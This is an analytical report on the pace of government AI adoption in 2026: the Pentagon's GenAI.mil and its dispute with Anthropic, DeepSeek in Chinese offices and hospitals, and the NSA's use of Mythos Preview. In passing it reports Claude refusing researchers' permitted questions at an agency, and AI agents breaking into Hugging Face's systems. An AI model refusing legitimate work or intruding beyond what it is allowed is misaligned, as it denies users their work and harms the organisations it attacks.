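Surveys and trials have hardly covered staff who work on military networks. But Pentagon officials have talked about their AI programme so often since December 2025 that outsiders can follow it almost month by month. Most of the figures come from the people who run the programme, and they rarely explain how they counted.

### From in-house chatbots to GenAI.mil

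When Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary for research and engineering, gave this figure at a conference in September 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes him describing the tools used in January 2025 as "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places.

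On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. By early February 2026 the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all chosen GenAI.mil as their preferred AI platform. Its models are approved at impact level 5, so staff may enter controlled information but nothing classified.

### The orders of January 2026

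Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026 that required officials to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. Any office that denied a request for its data had to justify the denial within seven days. Hegseth also gave a team the power to waive rules not set by statute.

Hegseth called the team a "barrier removal SWAT team" in a speech that month at SpaceX's site in Texas. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the team belongs to the research and engineering office, which Emil Michael heads, and can take disputes to the deputy secretary. Hegseth also gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI work, 30 days to define measures of how fast its main projects deploy AI. After that, the office had to report on them at least monthly.

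Hegseth named testing, authorities to operate, contracting and data sharing as barriers. The team can waive a testing requirement that exists only in the department's own directives, but it can't waive a law, such as a statutory duty to protect federal data. An outsider who sees a fast approval therefore can't tell whether the assessors worked faster or checked less.

The Pentagon was also short of staff to ask such questions. Its Responsible AI Division, which promotes the department's ethical framework for AI, had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to a GAO audit published in October and summarised in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO was being reorganised under Michael. Other offices also test AI,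 so the vacancies don't prove that testing suffered, but they are a poor sign in a year when the number of users was rising so quickly.

The condition of the military's data made the orders on data harder to carry out. Hegseth wanted every service secretary and component head to submit a catalogue of data holdings within 30 days. In October, nine months later, officials were still working to make the data usable, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles about 13 billion transactions, was standardising processes that differed across the agency and trying to settle on a single authoritative source. Supply records can remain incompatible even if a seven-day rule stops offices from sitting on requests.

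### What the user totals count

| Date | Reported figure | How officials or reporters described it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 80,000 | People using generative AI in the department |
| May 2026 | more than 1.3 million | GenAI.mil users, after about five months |
| 15 June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" |
| 2 July 2026 | almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it |
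| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | People who seem to use it almost every day |
| 24 September 2026 | more than 2 million | Users in one week |

Mazol's two figures for September are the most informative because he separated people who have used the platform from those who use it nearly every day. His account contradicts *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), which described all 1.5 million as daily users and gave 80,000 as the number of users at the December launch. According to Mazol, the 80,000 were using older tools almost a year before the launch, and only about half a million people used the platform nearly every day in September.

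The last figure in the table, more than 2 million users in one week, conflicts with the total of 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes the weekly figure to a top Pentagon official. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number at the start of July. The weekly figure might also count something other than individual people. Until the Pentagon publishes a definition, 1.7 million is the safer figure.

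By Mazol's numbers, about 57% of the 3 million people the platform is intended for have tried it. About 17% of the 3 million use it nearly every day, which is 29% of those who have tried it. At Britain's Department for Business and Trade, 30% of Copilot licence holders used the assistant on an average working day. The measures differ, but they suggest that American military staff used their chatbot about as heavily as British officials used theirs. The Pentagon case stands out more for its size and speed than for how heavily individuals use the tool.

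Pressure from above probably explains some of the speed. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes Michael as a promoter of the platform, and one official told Vincent in September that they rejected any work the team had not run through AI. In the Bass model, such pressure is outside influence, which can produce fast early adoption without much imitation. The totals loosely fit that pattern. They reached 1.3 million in five months and almost 1.7 million in under seven, then barely changed for twelve weeks, if Mazol's September figure was current.

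### The dispute with Anthropic

Staff were supposed to get Claude on GenAI.mil as well. Anthropic had been the first developer of advanced models whose tools were used in classified government work, and the military had used them since 2024. The company loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

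In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which ruled out both prohibitions. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from the appeal court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

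The Pentagon held that it should be able to use software it buys for anything the law allows. Michael also argued that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and might make it stop working when troops needed it. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The government also presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

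Anthropic replied that the conversation about the operation had been a misunderstanding and that it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off. It had also resolved the refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The two sides also describe the limits differently. In November, Michael told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account goes well beyond the two prohibitions in the court record and is hard to reconcile with reports that analysts used Claude to help identify potential targets.

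### Two laws and two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts disagreed because the laws define that risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 requires the danger to come from an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

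On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under section 3252. She also found that the designation violated Anthropic's right to free speech, because officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252, which is the narrower law. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that motive doesn't matter under FASCSA. Even if Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it, the company decides how to train the next version, which the Pentagon will need.

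The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that it appears in FASCSA beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it implies deception. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract isn't manipulating anything. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The majority's argument about training seems to apply to any company that develops its own models, which supports her warning.

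Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident prediction.

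For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. Contractors have to remove it only if a contracting officer specifically directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A planner who wants to know where Claude is still running would therefore have to check each contract.

### Whether the migration finished

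Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all the work involving Palantir and its Maven system had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month. He didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, contracts or people.

On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson repeated the statement in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. 5 October was 213 days after the removal order, 33 days past its 180-day limit.

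The BBC had asked because several people told it that Claude was still in wide use. Its report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites people familiar with the matter who say the department was using Claude as late as the previous week for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Some of the BBC's sources were former officials and contractors, whose knowledge may have been out of date, and some of the use they described could fall within Michael's remaining 10%. But if they were right about how widely Claude was used, his 90% figure was too high or misleading.

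Michael's later answer was also narrower than "ceased". On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not exclude other uses. Officials have twice declared the migration finished, and it probably is for combat and intelligence systems, but no outside body has confirmed it.

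Even on the official account, the removal took seven months, although the secretary had ordered it directly and OpenAI's models already had permission to run on secret networks. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play". The order also came at a bad time, since Hegseth announced the phase-out on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

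The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic may not last, and an office that has just removed Claude could be asked to put it back. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in early September that the administration was not entirely in agreement about the company. Trump met Amodei twice at the White House later that month.

### Language models on secret networks

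Vincent quotes Michael as saying that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". GPT-4o had been approved for secret networks since early 2025. If Michael is right, the department still did not rely on it more than a year later. Approval dates can therefore be a badly misleading guide to how widely a particular model has spread.

The May 2026 agreements with eight companies were meant to prevent such dependence. They covered AI for networks at IL6 and what the Pentagon called IL7, but did not replace the security approvals required before use. In January, Hegseth had promised leading models on every network "very soon". In September, Mazol still said frontier models would be extended to the networks for SECRET, Top Secret and specially restricted work.

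Some classified users had language models all along through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage. According to the BBC's sources, data from Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Officials also often used the models to write one-page briefs for their superiors. By September more than 100,000 people used Maven, according to a headline of Harper's, and in October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts.

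Nobody has said how many Maven users work with its language models. Some users may only open maps and never send a question to a model, and people without accounts may act on briefs that a model drafted. The number of people whose work the models affect could therefore be lower or higher than the 100,000.

Michael says people who use Maven prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending a decision he had helped to make, so his claim is weak evidence about quality. A former senior official told the BBC that people in government had been concerned about moving from Anthropic's tools to others.

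### The 30-day target and the lags so far

| Model or product | Counted from | Permitted or available | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at IL4 and IL5 | Public release, May 2024 | By 3 September 2024 | Under 4 months |
| GPT-4o, Top Secret cloud | Public release, May 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-4o at IL6 | Public release, May 2024 | Early February 2025 | Just under 9 months |
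| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Public release, November 2022 | 31 August 2026 | 3 years 9 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Officials' promise, December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | Almost 9 months |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Promised date, end of January 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 7 months |

None of these comes close to 30 days. The GPT-4o dates are from before Hegseth's memo, so they only show how far the department was from 30 days before he signed it. The ChatGPT and Grok dates are a better test of whether it obeyed him. He said in his January speech that Grok would go live "later this month", but it arrived on the same day as ChatGPT, 234 days after he signed the memo.

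The US military received its own ChatGPT "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). If testing a new service takes months, the department can meet a 30-day target only if developers hand over their models well before release or assessors test less.

The memo's target may still be realistic for updating models in products already on the platform. It applies to models, and the long waits in 2026 were for products from suppliers new to the platform. Once ChatGPT is on GenAI.mil, OpenAI could replace the model behind it without the Pentagon having to approve a whole new service. Officials told Vincent that staff could use "approved versions" of ChatGPT and Grok, which does not show how recent those versions were. If the models had come out in August, the department could claim to have met the target on the same day that it ended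 a nine-month wait for the product.

A planner should therefore estimate the lag for a new supplier separately from the lag for an update to a service already in use. Seven to nine months is a fair estimate for a new supplier at the Pentagon in 2026. There is no published figure for updates, but the monthly speed reports that Hegseth ordered from the CDAO would be the natural place to look for one.

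### Agents and the limits of the platform

In April a senior official said that staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, and by May the reported count was in the hundreds of thousands. The official who complained in September of having no agents, no programming access and no link to e-mail was describing the same platform. That complaint is consistent with the user totals, because someone who has only typed questions into a chat window counts as a user, but it is harder to reconcile with the agent counts.

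The Pentagon says staff can use its ChatGPT service to chat, upload files, set up projects and make custom GPTs, which are saved versions of the chatbot with their own instructions. More features are planned. If the agent count includes saved assistants like custom GPTs, it measures how many sets of instructions people have written, and most of the "agents" may take no action on their own. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that the department was still looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents.

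Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a task force that builds tools alongside the soldiers who will use them. His team developed an agent with the 101st Airborne Division that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, he said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both time savings are the builder's figures, which don't measure errors. The method is slow to spread to other units because it needs engineers who work alongside a unit and trained enthusiasts who introduce the tool to the next one.

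Limited computing power may hold back the move from chatbots to agents. Stanley said he was scared to see AI going into everything, mainly because neither the Pentagon nor industry has the capacity to run it. An agent working through a long task usually needs far more computing power than a chatbot answering one question, so a department that can give everyone a chatbot may still be unable to give everyone an agent.

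### Classifying documents with AI

On 5 October Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot of AI for classifying documents. The department has six months to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools the Air Force developed. Hundreds of officials can currently make the initial decision to classify a piece of information, and the Air Force says their methods lead to frequent errors and over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

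If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of these original decisions, according to the memo that Lawrence reviewed with Vincent. The phrase could describe a database in which officials record their decisions, which would mean ACME was integrated into the department's procedures. It could also describe a system that decides for them, which would give ACME authority to act in a task that the Pentagon has always reserved for designated people.

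Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, but that an AI system could also misclassify documents faster than people do, possibly without anyone noticing. He added that an adversary can piece together a secret from documents that are each harmless on their own. Language models make this easier. Garrett Lee, of the software company Broadcom, gave the example of a model with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If someone asks it which units will be least ready in 60 days, the answer is more sensitive than any of the data it draws on. Impact levels grade a service by the data that goes into it, so they offer limited protection against this.

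### Which levels of use had a diffusion event

Access rose severalfold within months. About 80,000 people used generative AI in January 2025, and at least 1.3 million had used GenAI.mil by May 2026.

Regular use very probably at least tripled too. The half million near-daily users in September 2026 were six times the number of people who had used generative AI at all in January 2025. Use of the older chatbots may have grown before GenAI.mil opened, but regular use would have less than tripled only if about 170,000 people were already using them nearly every day by December 2025, more than double the total number of users eleven months earlier.

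Neither rise shows that AI spread as fast in sensitive domains. GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, much of it administrative, and Mazol's half million users could be writing travel claims or planning supply routes. Some of the controlled information they enter would do real harm if it leaked, so some of this use is surely in sensitive domains, but nobody has published how much.

The case for an event at the level of integration rests on Maven. Claude was so deeply built into the department's systems that removing it took seven months, and analysts used language models on intelligence in wartime. This is strong evidence of deep use but weak evidence of how quickly it spread, because the military had been using Claude since 2024 and nobody has published how many procedures depended on it in any earlier month. The switch from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok was quick for military purchasing, but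 it didn't necessarily increase use. The Marine Corps accounts could show a datable jump if the Corps publishes figures from before and after its order.

There is no public evidence that the US military has given AI systems authority to act. In accounts of Maven, models suggest targets and draft briefs, and people decide what to do with them. Secret programmes may have gone further. ACME is the most visible place to watch for a change, since its first deployment is due by early April 2027. A classification that took effect before any official had read it would be evidence of that change.

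## Sudden adoption in Chinese public offices and in cyber defence

The US military got its chatbots through contracts, security reviews and orders from the top, but adoption elsewhere has sped up for other reasons. In early 2025, Chinese public offices adopted a free model within weeks of its release. In April 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, was reportedly using a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic the month before.

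### DeepSeek in local government

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It is also open-weight, and anyone may modify it and use it commercially for free.

Local officials in China moved quickly to adopt DeepSeek's AI models. *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) reported on 18 February that Guangzhou had put a DeepSeek model on its government extranet, a private network it shares with selected outside users. Two days later, The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reported that Zhengzhou's Communist Party chief had urged senior officials to master such models and use them for analysis and decisions. A photo caption in the original report, by Dang, called this the first time that party officials had been urged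 to adopt a particular technology.

According to the most widely quoted count, by the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding, 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March (Thome, 2025, *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*). Thome's examples suggest that the phrase covers very different uses. Beijing's city government had an assistant that answered businesses' questions about registration and forms. Guiyang had a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that, according to a city official, could recommend first aid. In district governments, tasks ranged from proofreading to finding lost people, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek drives AI adoption by local Chinese governments from Shenzhen to Kunshan*.

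Guiyang's dispatch system is the clearest example of integration in a sensitive domain, since a bad recommendation could lead to a death. Most of the other tasks are paperwork or public information. Thome judged that the technology was still limited to customer and business services in the short term. She doesn't explain how Zhiding checked its 72 cases, and a city with one chatbot on its website may count the same as a city that rebuilt its dispatch system. The count is therefore fair evidence that the number of governments with access rose from zero to dozens in under two months, but it doesn't show how many officials used the model or how often.

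Officials also had reasons to exaggerate. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), national leaders encouraged local governments to speed up AI deployment across critical infrastructure. An official who wants to please those leaders can announce a deployment long before staff rely on it. Cai reported in *China welcomes its new 'AI civil servants', but not everyone is happy* that many workers feared for their jobs.

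### What open weights removed

The parameters of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls or has approved. To use one, an office needs the developer's consent and a contract, and it must either send its data to those machines or persuade the supplier to build a separate copy behind the office's own defences. Microsoft had to build such a copy before GPT-4o could run on classified American networks.

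A public office doesn't need the developer's consent to adopt an open-weight model. It downloads the parameters, installs them on its own servers and keeps its data there. The developer can't later change or withdraw the installed model, whereas one of the Pentagon's worries about Anthropic was that it might do so. The office still needs security approval, testing and hardware. Thome names computing power and energy as bottlenecks in many parts of China, although many of the country's new data centres stood unused.

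The rush in February 2025 probably happened because R1 was famous and better than earlier open models, and because leaders were telling officials to use it. Open weights can't be the whole explanation, since Alibaba had published the weights of capable Chinese models in 2024 and DeepSeek had published an earlier model that December. The public record doesn't show how much of the rush was due to leaders' instructions and how much to cities copying one another.

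Free models are also harder to trace through procurement records. Analysts of American AI spending can search contracts for suppliers' names, but an office that downloads a model onto machines it already owns may never publish a tender.

### Hospitals and the tests they did not publish

The best evidence on quality comes from hospitals, because researchers later checked what the hospitals had announced. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), a review by researchers in Wuhan and Shenzhen, searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By late June 2025 it had found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals, excluding hospitals that only intended to use DeepSeek.

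The first hospital deployment was on 10 February, less than four weeks after R1's release. A month later there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. (The review's summary gives the number of hospitals as 37, which is apparently the number of deployments.) Only 15 more hospitals joined over the next three and a half months. As with GenAI.mil's user totals, the steep start and later slowdown suggest that outside influence drove adoption more than imitation did.

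At least 37 of the 58 deployments ran privately, and the hospitals didn't disclose the arrangement for the other 21. The developer's consent mattered in practice because most of these hospitals chose private installations, which open weights make easy.

Hospitals intended 35 of the deployments to help with diagnosis, 23 to recommend treatments or medicines, 29 for clinical notes and 28 for appointments. Many deployments had several purposes. Yet hospitals mentioned testing before deployment in only 21 cases and reported results in 13. None explained how it had tested the model or on which patients' data. Five disclosures included possible risks and ways to deal with them.

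Hospitals may have run good tests and kept them private, but outside research could not have reassured them. Only two studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases appeared before April 2025, after at least 33 of these hospitals had installed it. None of the 27 studies in the review examined a system that a hospital was using, and half tested the model on 21 cases or fewer. A later review by Zhang et al. (2026) still found the evidence on DeepSeek in medicine mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

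Larger totals are less trustworthy. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment article, also claims that patient follow-up became 40 times more efficient. China Innovation Watch reports more than 700 hospitals but gives no source for the figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor use medicine to illustrate how slowly high-stakes work changes, but nearly half of China's leading hospitals announced a model within five months, most often for diagnosis. The review, however, records what hospitals intended the model to do. If doctors rarely open it, or ignore its advice, deep use would still be rare and Narayanan and Kapoor's view would hold. Logs of how often doctors consulted the model and then changed a diagnosis would settle whether use is deep.

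### Military and police buyers

The main public evidence of adoption by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, comes from a procurement website. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents from a six-month period requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so these requests were a tiny share of military buying. The site doesn't list secret purchases.

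In its own search, Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung had seen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The two searches may have covered different notices, so Cheung's higher count could still be right, but about a dozen is the safer minimum.

A tender shows that a military office wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers used it. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, also relies on procurement requests. It covers three years and includes models by Alibaba, iFlytek and others, so DeepSeek may have sped up a military search for language models that had already begun.

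A senior aircraft engineer told a Chinese news service in 2025 that his team used DeepSeek in its research. This is direct testimony that a weapons designer's team used the model, but not that commanders rely on it in battle. PLA researchers have proposed using DeepSeek throughout the chain from sensors to commanders, but most of their articles describe systems they hope to build.

In the same literature, Chinese military researchers warned that R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive tactical advice. Defence institutes complained that tests had used too few cases to support firm conclusions. Planners in other countries should take these complaints at least as seriously as the performance claims, because the writers had little to gain by criticising a national success.

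Chinese police were trying out DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and analysing surveillance video. Cheung and Lau describe most of these uses as pilots. They add that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting and other basic tasks. This sounds plausible, but the book they cite for it came out in 2024, before R1 existed.

### Mythos Preview and the NSA

In cyber defence, the pressure came from the abilities of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic released it to only about 40 selected organisations because of its ability to attack computer systems, according to Security Boulevard's *NSA confirms use of Anthropic's Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began tracking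 in 2023.

Defenders have reason to want such a model early, because the skill that attackers could use to find flaws also lets defenders find and repair them first. That advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, so an agency that waits a year for approval may lose it altogether.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, less than three weeks after the model's limited release. GPT-4o took eight months after its public release to gain permission for use on Top Secret networks. The comparison is loose, because nobody has said which network the NSA used or whether it had been testing Mythos Preview earlier.

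Security Boulevard's headline says that the NSA "confirms" its use, but the article relies on the same two anonymous sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Axios's sources also said that use was spreading within the department, but there is no public figure for how many people had access. On this evidence, the NSA adopted the model quickly, but we cannot tell whether use rose severalfold afterwards. Kanchwala (2026), in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, wrote that the model was reportedly helping the agency detect vulnerabilities. The NSA does both defensive work and espionage, and detecting vulnerabilities could serve either.

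AISI also had access to the model, but for testing. Planners who count the government bodies with access to a model should count such testers separately from agencies that use it in their daily work.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the NSA's position odd. The department had allowed 180 days to remove the company's products, which made sense for systems already in place, but Mythos Preview was new. The government was also arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while the military, according to Axios, was using them more widely. Emil Michael said in November that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", which allows for this kind of exception.

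The case suggests that a formal ban can fail to stop a security agency that fears falling behind. Because nobody announced the exception, outsiders can't tell who approved the NSA's use of the model, what data the agency put into it or whether anyone tested it on the agency's work first.

Unauthorised users can still gain access to a model that is restricted to chosen customers. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, describes unauthorised users getting into Mythos through an outside contractor. Each additional organisation given access brings more staff, contractors and passwords to protect.

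Pressure on defenders grew during the year. In an AISI test published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it told organisations to review their risk assessments.

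### How long restricted access can hold a capability back

A developer can refuse to sell a model, but it can't stop another company from publishing the weights of an equally good one. The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a restriction will matter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this delay averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its researchers combine many benchmark results into one index. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which it would have matched the leading closed model. They resampled the benchmark data many times and counted the open-weight model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the delay was six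 months.

Measurements of cyber ability alone give somewhat longer delays.

| What researchers measured | Models or period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
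| Cyber ability (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models on short tasks and on simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks. In the longer simulations, it only did as well as a closed model from the previous November. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, from the American government's testing centre, reports the same result as AISI's short tasks.

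Epoch's four-month estimate probably understates the gap for the most dangerous models. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which inflates their scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch's index also leaves out models with too few public results, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

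A sudden jump may take longer to copy than ordinary progress. AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months was not a forecast of when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

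Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August, but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. If the six-to-seven-month lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement, the model matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. So six months after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, the public probably still had no open-weight model that equalled it.

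Other events can end a restriction much sooner. Someone may steal the model or misuse a contractor's access, or a rival may sell a comparable closed model. GPT-5.5 went on sale to software developers on 23 April, the same month as Mythos Preview's limited release. Selling access gives up less control than releasing the weights, because OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut them off, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

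Planners can best treat four months as an early warning date for an open-weight model to match a new model's cyber ability, and six to ten months as a more likely range, though the wait could be longer after an unusual jump. Government approval can take about as long. In 2026, a new supplier took seven to nine months to reach GenAI.mil's users. A defending agency that starts the ordinary approval process on the day a model is released could therefore receive it after criminals have an open-weight equivalent without safeguards.

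Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a model behind the frontier, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Agencies that take weeks to install updates are more exposed to such attacks than the lag in these models' overall ability would suggest.

Open weights help defenders as well, because they can use the models without a developer adding them to a list of approved users. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted there thinks such examples prove little, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. That objection is strong for organisations with few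 technical staff, but much weaker for a security agency with its own engineers and servers.

### A free model and a fear of attack

Chinese cities faced no emergency in February 2025. Their old hotlines and paperwork still worked, so doing nothing would have caused little harm. In the cases of remote work and armoured vehicles, the harm from doing nothing helps to explain the rush. In China, a free model and encouragement from above were enough to spread access widely. GenAI.mil spread in a similar way, except that Chinese offices did not have to negotiate with a supplier.

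The NSA's reported adoption fits the older emergencies better. Officials could name a risk in waiting, and they apparently accepted a conflict with their own department's policy to avoid it. They still needed Anthropic's agreement because the model's parameters were not public. An equally frightened agency in another country might have to wait for a foreign company's permission, whereas any ministry with suitable servers could copy what Guangzhou did.

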